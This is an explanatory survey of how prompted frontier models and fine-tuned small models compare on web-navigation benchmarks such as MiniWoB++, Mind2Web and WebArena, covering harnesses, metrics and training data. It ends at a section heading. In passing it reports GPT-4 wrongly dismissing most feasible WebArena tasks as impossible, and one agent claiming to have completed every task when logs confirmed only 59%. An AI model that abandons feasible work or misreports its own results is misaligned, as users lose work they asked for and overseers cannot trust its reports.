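# Zero-Shot Frontier Language Models and Fine-Tuned Small Models on Web-Navigation Tasks: How Large the Gap Is and Where It Appears

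## What is compared and how the gap is measured

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. It takes an instruction such as "book me a flight to Denver", reads a page, chooses an action, and repeats this with each resulting page until it finishes or gives up. Developers build web agents in two main ways. Some take a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of the day (GPT-4 in 2023, for example), and describe the task in a prompt. Others take a small model, with up to about 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and fine-tune it, or train it further, on browser tasks.

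Since 2023, fine-tuned small models have often beaten prompted frontier models on standard web-navigation benchmarks. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what each model was given beforehand and how testers measured success. Many published comparisons are also between systems that differ in several ways at once.

### One step of a browser task

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Denver on 12 March to be booked, and the browser opens an airline's search page. The model can't access the browser window directly, so the software around it, called the harness, must convert the page into input the model accepts.

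The harness can send the HTML, which is the code from which the browser draws the page. It can send a screenshot. Or it can send the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive technology. For the flight search form, part of the tree might look like this:

```
12  textbox 'From', focused
13  textbox 'To'
14  textbox 'Departure date'
15  button  'Search flights'
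```

A page's HTML is far longer than its accessibility tree. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Enomoto, Obara and colleagues measured an average input of 56,653 tokens (word fragments) per step with HTML and 6,720 with the tree on a set of office tasks.

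The tree is brief, but it lacks information when a website labels its elements incompletely, as many do. It also has no standard format. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), for example, prints a "rich" and a "simple" version of the same shop-administration page. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers phones and desktop programs as well as browsers, relies mainly on screenshots because not every application supplies clean structural data.

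The harness sends the model the page, the instruction, usually some record of earlier actions, and a list of allowed actions. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows clicking, hovering, typing, pressing key combinations, opening, closing and switching tabs, going back and forward, and visiting an address. The model replies in text and may reason for a few lines before writing a command such as `fill('12', 'Boston')`, which means "put Boston into element 12". The harness passes that command to the browser, the airline's site responds (perhaps with a drop-down list of Boston airports), and the harness captures the changed page for the next step.

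Grounding means turning an intention, such as "enter the departure city", into a specific element on the page (element 12, say) or a position on a screenshot. A model with a sensible plan can still fail at grounding by naming an element that does not exist or clicking a button hidden behind a menu. Some harnesses help the model recover. The BrowserGym framework, for example, adds the browser's error message to the model's next input (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*).

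### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In offline evaluation, testers compare the model's predicted actions with a recording of a person's actions, without running a browser. In live evaluation, the agent acts on real websites, and a judge model often decides whether it did the task. A judge model is a language model that reads the record of an attempt. A third method, between these two, uses working copies of websites on the researchers' own servers, where the agent can act freely and a program can check the result.

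- MiniWoB++ (2018) consists of small synthetic pages with short exercises, such as ticking boxes or forwarding an email.
- CompWoB (2023) chains two to eight of those exercises into one task.
- Mind2Web (2023) holds recordings of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites.
- WebLINX (2024) holds recordings from 155 real websites in which a user gives instructions in conversation.
- WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office.
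- WorkArena (2024) sets office tasks, such as ordering equipment or filtering a list, on the business platform ServiceNow.
- WebVoyager (2024) sends agents to 15 live websites and uses a judge model.
- Online-Mind2Web (2025) has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, which people or a judge model score.

### Training, prompting and the word "zero-shot"

Every model in these comparisons is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, including web pages. Most general models then go through chat tuning, in which developers train them on instructions paired with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, until they reliably do what users ask.

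In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a handful of worked examples, called exemplars, into the prompt, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its parameters. In imitation training, developers collect trajectories, which are recorded sequences of pages and actions, and adjust the model's parameters until it reproduces the recorded action at each page. *MolmoWeb* (2026) is a recent agent trained this way. When the trajectories come from a stronger model, the procedure is called distillation.

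Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt tasks itself and strengthens the behaviour that led to success. It needs a signal of success and many attempts, which is awkward on real websites. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* that a wrong password can freeze an account and that an email can go to the wrong person.

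The systems learned from very different amounts of data. In Furuta and colleagues' table of MiniWoB++ results, the prompted agents used about 100 worked examples, while the team's own fine-tuned model, WebGUM, trained on 401,000 recorded episodes. An older system, CC-Net, trained on 2.4 million recorded episodes and billions of frames of reinforcement learning.

Strictly, a zero-shot model gets instructions but no exemplars and no training on the task. The literature does not always keep to this definition. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three exemplars each, so their result is few-shot, though it is easily mistaken for zero-shot. The fine-tuned models in the comparison had trained on 1,009 tasks, and Deng and colleagues write that the comparison is not fair. The GPT-4 agents in *WebArena* were also few-shot, with two exemplars.

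The CompWoB study, *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023), uses "zero-shot" in two senses. It applies the term to one prompting condition because the prompt contains no exemplars, and to the whole evaluation because no system had seen an example of the tested combinations of tasks. In the second, looser sense, a small model trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of the separate tasks still counts as zero-shot.

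A model with no exemplars can lose points because it does not know the expected answer format or the conventions of a particular test site, and two or three exemplars may fix much of that. Part of such a gap therefore comes from missing information and is weak evidence of how well the model can navigate. When both systems have seen the separate exercises, the gap instead measures the difference in how well they apply that practice to a new combination of them.

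*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use interactive environments to train general models in planning, tool use and error recovery. A 2026 frontier model that gets no exemplars may therefore have had plenty of practice with browsers during training, which was much less likely for GPT-3.5.

### Scores, points and ratios

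Deng and colleagues define the measures that most offline work uses. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the model picks an acceptable element. Step success rate is the share of steps at which the model also gets the operation right, including any text it types. If the model selects the "From" box on the flight page but types the wrong city, "Denver", it gets credit for the element but fails the step. Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

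A modest gap in step accuracy can become a large gap in task completion. Mind2Web tasks average 7.3 actions. If two agents get 90% and 80% of steps right on seven-step tasks, and errors are independent, the first completes 48% of tasks (0.9⁷) and the second 21% (0.8⁷), so a 10-point gap per step becomes a 27-point gap per task. Real errors are not independent, so the calculation is only a guide, but it shows why papers that report different measures can seem to disagree about the same pair of models.

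Offline step scores also don't capture how errors carry forward, because the tester supplies the correct history of earlier actions at each step, so a mistake at step two does not affect the score at step three. They also count a sensible alternative route as an error, because the recording holds only one route. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in WebArena by checking the outcome, such as whether the answer is right or whether the order exists in the shop's database.

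Outcome scoring usually gives no partial credit. One task in WebPageBench, a set of mock websites that log every action, is to buy an economy rail ticket, and success requires meeting seven conditions. An agent that meets six of them but chooses the wrong fare scores zero.

The same gap can look larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. Furuta and colleagues report that WebGUM improved on the best earlier offline method "by more than 45.8%". The success rates were 94.2% and 48.4%, so 45.8 is a difference in percentage points. WebGUM also succeeded about 1.9 times as often as the earlier method and failed about a ninth as often (5.8% against 51.6%). Percentage points are the safest default, because a ratio of success rates can make a small gap look large when both systems rarely succeed (4% against 2% is "twice as good"), and a ratio of failure rates can do the same when both rarely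 fail.

### What else differs between two systems

A fine-tuned small model and a prompted frontier model differ most obviously in training data and exemplars. They also differ in several less obvious ways, some of which can change a score as much as switching models does.

Page format is the clearest example of how test setup changes the measured gap. Enomoto and colleagues ran a range of prompted models on the same 330 WorkArena tasks and changed only how the models saw the pages. With the accessibility tree, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.4% of tasks and gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, completed 46.4%. With HTML, they completed 67.0% and 27.6%. The gap was therefore 6 points with the accessibility tree and 39 with HTML. Judging from the error logs, stronger models seem to benefit from the layout information in HTML, whereas gpt-oss-20b more often named elements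 that did not exist. If each model gets the format that suits it, the gap is about 21 points, which is probably the fairest figure.

Scores also depend on how much computation a system is allowed. In the same experiment, gpt-oss-20b scored 46.4% at its high reasoning setting and 20.0% at its low one, both with the tree. Enomoto and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 15 steps, while Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 for these tasks. Repeated attempts can inflate a score even more. An agent that solves half its tasks per attempt would solve three quarters of them in two independent attempts if success on either counts.

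A single sentence in the prompt can change a model's measured success rate. The first WebArena prompt included an instruction to stop if the model believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly dismissed 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

The harness bundles many such choices together, and it can reverse a ranking. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, ran the same models under several harnesses on 152 tasks:

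| Model | OpenHands harness | OpenManus harness |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | 57.2% | 82.2% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 62.5% | 59.2% |

The GPT model scores 5 points higher than Gemini with OpenHands, but Gemini scores 23 points higher with OpenManus. Each figure comes from a single run. The two harnesses also present pages differently (OpenManus adds a screenshot for these models), so page format may again explain some of the difference.

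Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collect similar reversals, mostly from programming benchmarks. They argue that testers should always disclose the harness and either hold it fixed or vary it systematically. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) suggests caution about stronger versions of this claim. It compared seven models across three harnesses on tasks without internet access. No harness did better than the others on average, although particular pairings of model and harness did differ.

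Browser work may well be more sensitive to the harness, because the harness determines how much of the page reaches the model. In WebPageBench, three models ran under both harnesses tested, and their scores averaged about 71% under OpenManus and 55% under OpenHands. Using the same harness for every model may still be unfair to a fine-tuned small model, which has usually learned one page format and one list of actions and may do badly with any other.

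On live websites, the judge adds its own error. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people score an agent called Browser Use on Online-Mind2Web, and they judged 30.0% of tasks complete. Three versions of a judge model gave 40.1%, 26.0% and 24.3% for the same attempts. *StructAgent* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 attempts. It wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14, and because those errors partly cancel, its overall success rate was 4.7 points below the human figure. An agent's own report is no substitute for a judge. Under OpenManus, gpt-5.6-luna reported finishing every WebPageBench task, but the logs confirmed only 59%.

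Finally, the date of a test matters because both models and websites change. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a company may update a commercial model without changing its version name, and websites change faster than models do. When Xue and colleagues re-examined 650 Mind2Web tasks in 2025, two years after the dataset appeared, 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. Scores on live websites from different years may therefore come from noticeably different tests, even if the benchmark has the same name.

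## MiniWoB++: single-page exercises

MiniWoB++ is the oldest benchmark in this comparison, and the top score on it has switched between fine-tuned and prompted models several times. It began in 2017 as MiniWoB, and a 2018 version added more exercises. The total is roughly 100 to 125, depending on the version.

Each exercise is a page about 160 pixels square, with an instruction above it. Four examples give an idea of the range:

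- In email-inbox-forward-nl, the agent must find Gisele's email and forward it to Siana.
- In choose-date, it must pick a given date from a pop-up calendar, which can mean clicking "Prev" many times to go back month by month.
- In use-autocomplete, it must enter an item that starts with "Se" and ends with "ia", using the list of suggestions that appears as it types.
- In guess-number, it must find a number between 0 and 9 from the page's feedback after each guess.

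Code in the page fills in new names, dates and other details for every attempt, then checks the outcome and returns a reward. Nobody has to judge the result, so testers can easily run 100 attempts per exercise. Attempts are short, averaging 3.6 actions.

A model trained on MiniWoB++ demonstrations is tested on the same exercises with different details. Its score therefore measures how well it learned these exercises and is only indirect evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar website.

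### From demonstrations to prompts

In 2022 the best system was CC-Net, a network that learned from about 6,300 hours of recordings of 77 people using the pages. After learning to imitate them, it scored 32.0% on the 56 exercises that most papers use. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 93.5%, the same as the human average.

WebN-T5, which Google researchers built the same year, started from T5, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 12,000 demonstrations, it scored 48.4%. This was well above CC-Net's imitation-only score and took one two-hundredth of the demonstrations, so pretraining on text evidently made up for much of the difference in training data. WebN-T5's performance varied widely by task, from always clicking the right button when the instruction named one to never managing to enter a date or a time.

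In early 2023, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer) showed that GPT-3.5 could far outperform WebN-T5 without training on the pages. Its method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), put two or three examples in the prompt for an exercise and averaged 90.6%.

RCI works as follows. Suppose the agent has to use a simulated command line to delete a file ending in ".rb".

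1. **Plan.** The model reads the instruction, the exemplars and a description of the allowed commands, and writes a numbered plan.
2. **Criticise.** The harness returns the plan and asks the model to find problems with it.
3. **Improve.** The model writes a new plan that takes account of its own criticism.
4. **Propose an action.** The model looks at the plan and at the actions so far, and proposes the next one.
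5. **Fit the action to the page.** The harness asks the model to reconsider the proposal in light of the current HTML. Here the model can use the actual file name, which it could not have known when it wrote the plan.
6. **Fit the action to the format.** If the command doesn't match one of the allowed patterns, the model rewrites it, up to three times. If it still doesn't match, the attempt fails.

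Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the exercise ends. They can catch small errors. In one email exercise, the model was about to type a reply without its final full stop, and step 5 restored it.

When Kim and colleagues removed parts of the procedure, success fell each time. Without the format step, it fell by 60% even on easy exercises. Many failures of earlier prompted agents may therefore have occurred because the model chose the right element to click but wrote the command in a form that the harness didn't accept. The procedure also needed a model already tuned to follow instructions. The original GPT-3, which lacked that tuning, did poorly.

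The evidence for the criticism step itself is weaker. In the CompWoB study, Furuta and colleagues reran RCI on six exercises with GPT-3.5 and varied the number of rounds. With three rewrites per action, adding one round of criticism raised the success rate on one exercise, left it unchanged on another and lowered it on four. The worst case was click-option, where the success rate fell from 79% to 56%. Kim and colleagues had reported 100% on that exercise with the same nominal settings, so their result may depend partly on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI was serving at the time.

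RCI also took more human effort than "two or three exemplars" suggests. In click-dialog-2, step 5 changed a correct action (closing a dialog box with its "x") to a wrong one (clicking "OK"), so Kim and colleagues left that step out. For click-menu, they added comments to the exemplars explaining that a menu opens when the mouse hovers over it. Such adjustments are sensible, but they require a person to watch the agent fail first.

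Two other prompting methods followed within months. AdaPlanner has the model write its plan as a short Python program with built-in checks. When a check fails, the model rewrites the rest of the program. AdaPlanner reached 92.9%.

Synapse relies on much more preparation. It reduces the page's HTML to a simple list and translates the instruction into explicit steps. For a calendar exercise, the steps might be to open the date picker, click "Prev" seven times, click "12" and submit. The designers chose one of seven kinds of translation for each exercise. Synapse reached 98.5% with GPT-3.5, the highest score of that period. Furuta and colleagues suspect that its lead comes from the hand-designed prompts. That seems right, since a person had already worked out how to operate many of the pages.

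### How training caught up

WebGUM, the fine-tuned model described in the previous section, closed most of the gap in 2023. It needed far more demonstrations than the 12,000 then available, so Furuta and colleagues used models to produce more. They first had a fine-tuned model similar to WebN-T5 attempt each exercise 100 times and kept the 2,800 successful attempts. They trained a better model on those and had it attempt each exercise 10,000 times, which produced 347,000 successes. Finally, they added 54,000 demonstrations from Synapse for exercises where their own model did badly.

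The starting model mattered as well as the quantity of data. WebGUM builds on Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had tuned to follow instructions. A 310-million-parameter WebGUM model trained on only the first 2,800 episodes scored 61.1%, beating WebN-T5, which was about ten times larger and was trained on more than four times as many demonstrations.

The full WebGUM also takes screenshots as input, and scored 94.2% with them and 88.7% with HTML alone. Most of that gain seems unrelated to the content of the images, because a version given random images instead still scored 92.2%. Screenshots did make a very large difference on a few exercises, such as booking a flight, where success rose by 50 points.

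HTML-T5, another 3-billion-parameter model from Google, used an architecture designed for long HTML documents and scored 85.6%. In the CompWoB study, Furuta and colleagues attributed much of the shortfall to their training data, which included only successful attempts. The data therefore had about 10,000 episodes for each easy exercise but few for the hard ones, with roughly 380 for choose-date and practically none for click-shades, where the model must select all the shades of a given colour.

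They rebalanced the data in three steps. First, they ran Synapse with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and collected 77,000 more demonstrations of 16 exercises that had too few. Next, they rated every exercise as easy, medium or hard from the average success rate of earlier agents. Then they deleted some of the episodes for the easy exercises and retrained the model. They tried several amounts of deletion:

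| Training data for HTML-T5 | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 347,000 | 85.6% |
| Plus demonstrations from Synapse | 424,000 | 94.1% |
| Half of all easy episodes deleted | 282,000 | 95.2% |
| More of the easy episodes deleted | 241,000 | 95.0% |

The model trained on 282,000 episodes is HTML-T5++. The new demonstrations accounted for 8.5 of the 9.6 points gained, and deleting easy episodes accounted for at most 1.1. Even that smaller gain is a little doubtful, because the team tested five saved versions of the model on the benchmark for each training set and reported the best one. The deletions did no harm, and they cut the training set by a third.

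HTML-T5++ learned its hardest exercises from the new demonstrations, which a large model had produced using Synapse's hand-built prompts. HTML-T5++ is therefore partly a distilled model, which matters when comparing training with prompting. Its success shows how well a small model can learn skills that a large one already has, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a small model could have learned them without help.

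### The ranking on 56 exercises

The two papers by Furuta and colleagues give these averages:

| System | How it learned the exercises | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebN-T5 | Fine-tuned | 48.4% |
| HTML-T5 | Fine-tuned | 85.6% |
| RCI with GPT-3.5 | Exemplars | 90.6% |
| AdaPlanner | Exemplars | 92.9% |
| Humans | n/a | 93.5% |
| CC-Net | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 93.5% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | Exemplars | 94.0% |
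| WebGUM | Fine-tuned | 94.2% |
| HTML-T5++ | Fine-tuned | 95.2% |
| Synapse with GPT-3.5 | Exemplars and hand-built prompts | 98.5% |

None of the prompted systems is zero-shot. For three reasons, the 1.2-point difference between HTML-T5++ and RCI with GPT-4 is weak evidence that a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4, although the table is often taken to show this.

The two scores cover different sets of exercises. Kim and colleagues left out five of the 56 (book-flight, click-pie and three versions of choose-date) because the pages were too long for the models' input limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and they included three others. Averaging their published scores for the resulting 54 exercises reproduces both RCI averages in the table. On the 51 exercises that both teams used, RCI with GPT-4 averages 94.1% and HTML-T5++ 94.9%. Counting the five missing exercises as failures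 is harsh, but an agent can't complete an exercise if it can't read the page. Scored that way, RCI with GPT-4 would drop to 85.7%.

Kim and colleagues also shortened some pages to fit. They limited the social-media exercises to between three and six posts, and three of the email exercises to between three and six emails.

Finally, the 94.0% score reported for GPT-4 doesn't come entirely from GPT-4. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only some exercises, and the two sets of RCI scores differ on just nine of the 54. The other 45 scores appear to come from GPT-3.5. A full run with GPT-4 might have scored higher or lower.

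By the end of 2023, both fine-tuned and prompted models could probably match or slightly exceed the human average on these exercises. Fine-tuning took far more demonstrations but less manual work than prompting.

### Which exercises training fixed

Averages this close hide large differences on individual exercises:

| Exercise | HTML-T5 | HTML-T5++ | RCI with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| click-shades | 0% | 100% | 100% |
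| guess-number | 13% | 100% | 20% |
| choose-date | 16% | 100% | not attempted |
| choose-list | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| click-menu | 37% | 96% | 100% |
| tic-tac-toe | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| social-media-all | 31% | 31% | 100% (shortened pages) |
| use-spinner | 7% | 6% | 96% |

Six exercises, the first five in the table and an easier version of choose-date, account for more than four fifths of the improvement from HTML-T5 to HTML-T5++. HTML-T5 was already near 100% on most of the others.

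Rebalancing gave click-shades and choose-date about 5,000 episodes each, and the model went from failing nearly always to succeeding every time on both. This is probably because each task follows a regular procedure that a model can learn from enough examples.

The use-spinner exercise, in which the agent clicks small arrows until a box shows the right number, doesn't fit that explanation. Its data also grew, from about 500 episodes to nearly 4,800, but success stayed at 6%. GPT-3.5 reached 88% with RCI and a few exemplars, so the exercise isn't especially hard for a language model. Something other than a shortage of data must have held HTML-T5++ back, but the scores don't show what.

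There are also exceptions in the other direction. The original training set contained almost no episodes of click-scroll-list or enter-time, yet HTML-T5 scored 99% and 100% on them, respectively. Either it learned the skill from similar exercises or its actual training data differed slightly from the published list.

On social-media-all, where the agent has to act on every post by one user, HTML-T5++ stayed at 31%. RCI scored 100%, but it used the shortened pages, so the comparison isn't fair. In tic-tac-toe, all three systems won only slightly more than half their games. Kim and colleagues found that their agent failed to block an opponent who was one move from winning, a weakness in looking ahead that has little to do with using a browser.

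The trained model's advantage is clearest in the guess-number exercise. RCI's plan was to try every number from 0 upwards, which could take more than 50 actions, and the model sometimes lost its place in the sequence. HTML-T5++ was trained on thousands of successful games and never failed.

### What happens without exemplars

The prompted systems above had all seen worked examples of MiniWoB++ exercises. Assouel, Marty and colleagues (2023), in *The Unsolved Challenges of LLMs as Generalist Web Agents*, compared models, page formats and sets of allowed actions without examples. They call the benchmark "suitable yet challenging" for zero-shot agents, although Synapse scored 98.5% on its pages in the same year.

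The study found that open models could compete with proprietary ones. Using the accessibility tree reduced accuracy somewhat but saved money, especially on larger pages. The best set of actions depended on the model, but another version of the study, *The Unsolved Challenges of LLMs in Open-Ended Web Tasks*, reports that actions written as code were the most effective. In both versions, the action format affected the result.

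The best zero-shot figures for comparison with the ranking above are in *WorkArena* (2024), because they cover the same 56 exercises as WebGUM:

| Model, zero-shot | 56 exercises | All 125 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 66.1% |

The prompt contained one generic example of how to format a reply and no examples of the exercises. The models could reason in writing before acting, and the harness retried up to four times when it couldn't parse a reply. The researchers searched for the best harness settings for each model, partly on MiniWoB++, so these scores reflect some tuning.

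Zero-shot GPT-3.5 was thus 42 points behind HTML-T5++. With RCI and exemplars, it was only 5 points behind. The comparison is rough, because the RCI figure comes from a slightly different set of exercises, some shortened pages and an earlier version of the model. Even so, most of the gap disappeared without any change to GPT-3.5's parameters. GPT-3.5 must already have had much of the necessary ability, but lacked information about the exercises and a reliable way to turn its plans into valid commands.

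Better general models also narrowed the gap. Given no exemplars, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 12 points below HTML-T5++. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, was close behind GPT-4o on these pages but much further behind on harder benchmarks.

The last column of the table shows that the usual 56 exercises are relatively easy. GPT-4o averaged 82.9% on those and 66.1% on all 125, which implies an average of about 52% on the other 69. Many of those 69 involve dragging objects or clicking at exact positions in a drawing, which is awkward for an agent that can only name page elements. In a separate run on all the exercises, giving GPT-4o screen coordinates raised its success rate from 68.2% to 72.6%.

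Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Explorer*, compare zero-shot models with small models that trained on other websites. They had GPT-4o agents explore real sites, make up tasks and carry them out, and then trained two small models on about 30,000 of the resulting trajectories. Neither model saw any MiniWoB++ demonstrations. Their results include:

| Model | Success rate on 46 exercises |
|---|---|
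| Phi-3.5V, before training | 35.9% |
| Explorer-4B (Phi-3.5V after training) | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 37.0% |
| Explorer-7B (Qwen2-VL-7B after training) | 53.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.0% |

This set of 46 exercises doesn't match the set of 56, and the difference is large. Llama 3 70B scores 48.7% in the Explorer comparison and 80.5% in *WorkArena*. The choice of exercises and the harness must both have contributed to this gap, but the published figures don't show how much each did. Subtracting GPT-4's 53.0% here from its 94.0% with RCI therefore doesn't give the value of exemplars.

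The most useful results in the Explorer table are the gains from training, which are 11 points for the smaller model and 16 for the larger, on pages unlike any in the training data. HTML-T5++ scored much higher on its own test, but it was trained on those same exercises. Explorer-7B's result is therefore better evidence that browser training can give a small model general skills.

Explorer and GPT-4 are effectively tied, although Pahuja and colleagues write that Explorer outperforms GPT-4. The two models' scores differ by 0.2 points, which is less than a single attempt is worth. Four runs of 46 exercises make 184 attempts, so each counts for about half a point. The GPT-4 score also comes from an earlier paper, whose setup may have differed.

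Training on agent tasks doesn't always help this much. AgentLM-7B and CodeActAgent-7B, two earlier small models whose training included some web demonstrations, scored 15.7% and 9.8% in the same comparison. They started from older base models, which probably explains part of the difference.

Prompted agents have continued to do well on MiniWoB++ when their designers gave them enough structure. *CAAP* (2024) reports 94.5% for an agent that sees only screenshots, which software converts into text for the language model, and acts only with a mouse and keyboard. Scores that high make it hard to distinguish strong systems, but the benchmark is still useful for studying training methods with little compute. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses it to test how long a 7-billion-parameter model should imitate a larger one before switching to reinforcement learning.

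### Whether trained models memorised the pages

A model could do well on MiniWoB++ by learning where the right element usually is, without understanding the page. In *Navigating WebAI*, Thil, Popa and Spanakis (2024) tested whether a small reproduction of WebN-T5 did this.

The model identifies page elements by number, and the numbers normally follow the order of elements in the HTML. In the recorded demonstrations, the right answers cluster around certain numbers, so a model can score higher by guessing those numbers. When Thil and colleagues shuffled the numbers in the test, leaving the visible page unchanged, the success rate on 40 exercises fell from 35.3% to 24.2%.

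They conclude that such models memorise the benchmark and don't really understand HTML. With about 100 attempts per exercise, the drop is too large to be chance, and it shows that the model relied partly on the numbers. But the model kept more than two thirds of its successes after the shuffle, so it must also have been using the text and type of the elements, at least on the exercises it could still do.

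The problem also seems easy to fix. When Thil and colleagues shuffled the numbers during training as well, the model could no longer rely on them and scored 37.9%, slightly better than the original. So the original model's reliance on numbers looks more like a result of its training data than a limit on what a small model can learn.

It's uncertain how far the finding extends to the stronger systems. Thil and colleagues used the "base" size of T5, which is far smaller than the 3-billion-parameter WebN-T5, and trained it on only about 56 recordings per exercise. They didn't test WebGUM or HTML-T5++, which were trained on many times more data. Furuta and colleagues found that starting from an instruction-tuned model made WebGUM better at handling altered HTML, which suggests the stronger models are less fragile.

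HTML-T5++ trained on thousands of episodes of nearly every exercise in its test, so we can't tell from its 95.2% score how much of its skill depends on the familiar layout. The prompted systems have a similar weakness, since Synapse uses prompts fitted by hand to the same pages.

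## Mind2Web: recorded pages and live websites

Unlike MiniWoB++, which uses small synthetic pages, Mind2Web (2023) consists of recordings of real websites. In its first results, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters clearly outscored GPT-4. About seven months later, a group that included some of the same researchers tested both kinds of model on live websites, and GPT-4 scored slightly higher. A version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots did far better than either. Much of the reversal between GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models comes from how each test counts success, but the systems also differed in more than their language models.

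### The recordings

Deng and colleagues picked popular US websites in travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to propose tasks and carry them out. For each action, a recording tool saved the page as it was beforehand, the element the person chose, and the operation (clicking, typing or selecting an option from a list).

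Mind2Web's instructions give a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. For example, one task is to compare the fare types for one adult flying from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin on 29 April. The pages have 1,135 elements on average, compared with 28 for the synthetic pages in MiniWoB++.

The recordings are tidier than ordinary browsing. Annotators practised each task and closed any pop-ups before recording, and the researchers later deleted unnecessary steps. The dataset also labels hovering and pressing Enter as clicks. The cleaning and relabelling simplify scoring, but they can affect how well a model trained on the recordings works on a live website.

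The training set has 1,009 tasks on 73 websites. The other tasks form three test sets, or splits, which differ in how unfamiliar they are to a model trained on that set:

- **New tasks:** 252 tasks on websites that also appear in the training set.
- **New websites:** 177 tasks on websites that the training set leaves out, though it covers others of the same kind.
- **New domains:** 912 tasks in information and services, two areas that are entirely absent from the training set.

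### How MindAct chooses an action

Few models in 2023 could read the full HTML of such pages, and doing so was expensive for those that could. Deng and colleagues therefore built MindAct, a two-stage agent.

1. **Ranking.** A small model with 86 million parameters, fine-tuned on the training set, reads the task, the earlier actions and a description of one page element. It scores how likely that element is to be the next target. After scoring every element, it passes on the top 50.
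2. **Choosing.** A larger model sees the parts of the page around these candidates and answers multiple-choice questions. Each question offers up to five candidates and a "None of the above" option. The candidates it picks go into new groups, and this repeats until one remains or the model has rejected them all. The model also names the operation and any text to type.

Fifty candidates form ten groups in the first round, with one question per group. The right element can be in only one group, so "None" is the right answer to at least nine of the ten questions.

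The ranker's top 50 elements included the right one at 88.9% of steps on new tasks, 85.3% on new websites and 85.7% on new domains. At the remaining steps, even a perfect second-stage model would fail. GPT-4 used the same ranker, so the "prompted" agent in this comparison also included a small model trained on Mind2Web.

The multiple-choice format made a large difference. A 220-million-parameter Flan-T5 model fine-tuned to write out its target directly succeeded at 17.5% of steps on new tasks, while a model of the same size using MindAct succeeded at 41.0%.

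### Scores on the recordings

These are the step success rates for the main models. Flan-T5-XL is the 3-billion-parameter version.

| Model | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, on GPT-4's 50 tasks per split | 47.9% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4, three exemplars, 50 tasks per split | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5, three exemplars | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |

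To save money, Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per split and gave it 10 candidates per step instead of 50. The gaps between its scores and Flan-T5-XL's full results are 16, 9 and 13 points, but on the same 50 tasks they are 12, 3 and 8 points. The same-task figures are better to use, though with so few tasks the 3-point gap on new websites could easily be chance.

The shorter candidate list probably made little difference. It must have left out the right element more often, but it also gave GPT-4 fewer wrong elements to consider. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) later ran a newer GPT-4 with all 50 candidates on 30 tasks per split. The newer model scored 32.3%, 27.0% and 29.7%, close to the original result.

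Flan-T5-XL's lead over GPT-4 came from fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues also tested the model without fine-tuning, which is the only strictly zero-shot result in their study. It was then far behind GPT-4, choosing the right element at 10.8%, 7.8% and 11.7% of steps on the three splits. Fine-tuning on about a thousand recorded tasks raised these figures to 55.1%, 42.0% and 42.1%, ahead of GPT-4.

Part of what the fine-tuned model learned applied only to the websites in its training set. Its step success rate was 13 points lower on new websites than on new tasks on familiar websites, but it was no lower on new domains than on new websites. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the variety of website designs, since tasks in different domains often use the same basic operations.

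No model could reliably finish a task. The best whole-task success rate was 7.1%, from a mid-sized Flan-T5 on new tasks. GPT-4 finished one task out of 50 (2.0%) on each split, so the whole-task scores are weak evidence of which model was better.

### Why GPT-3.5 kept answering "None"

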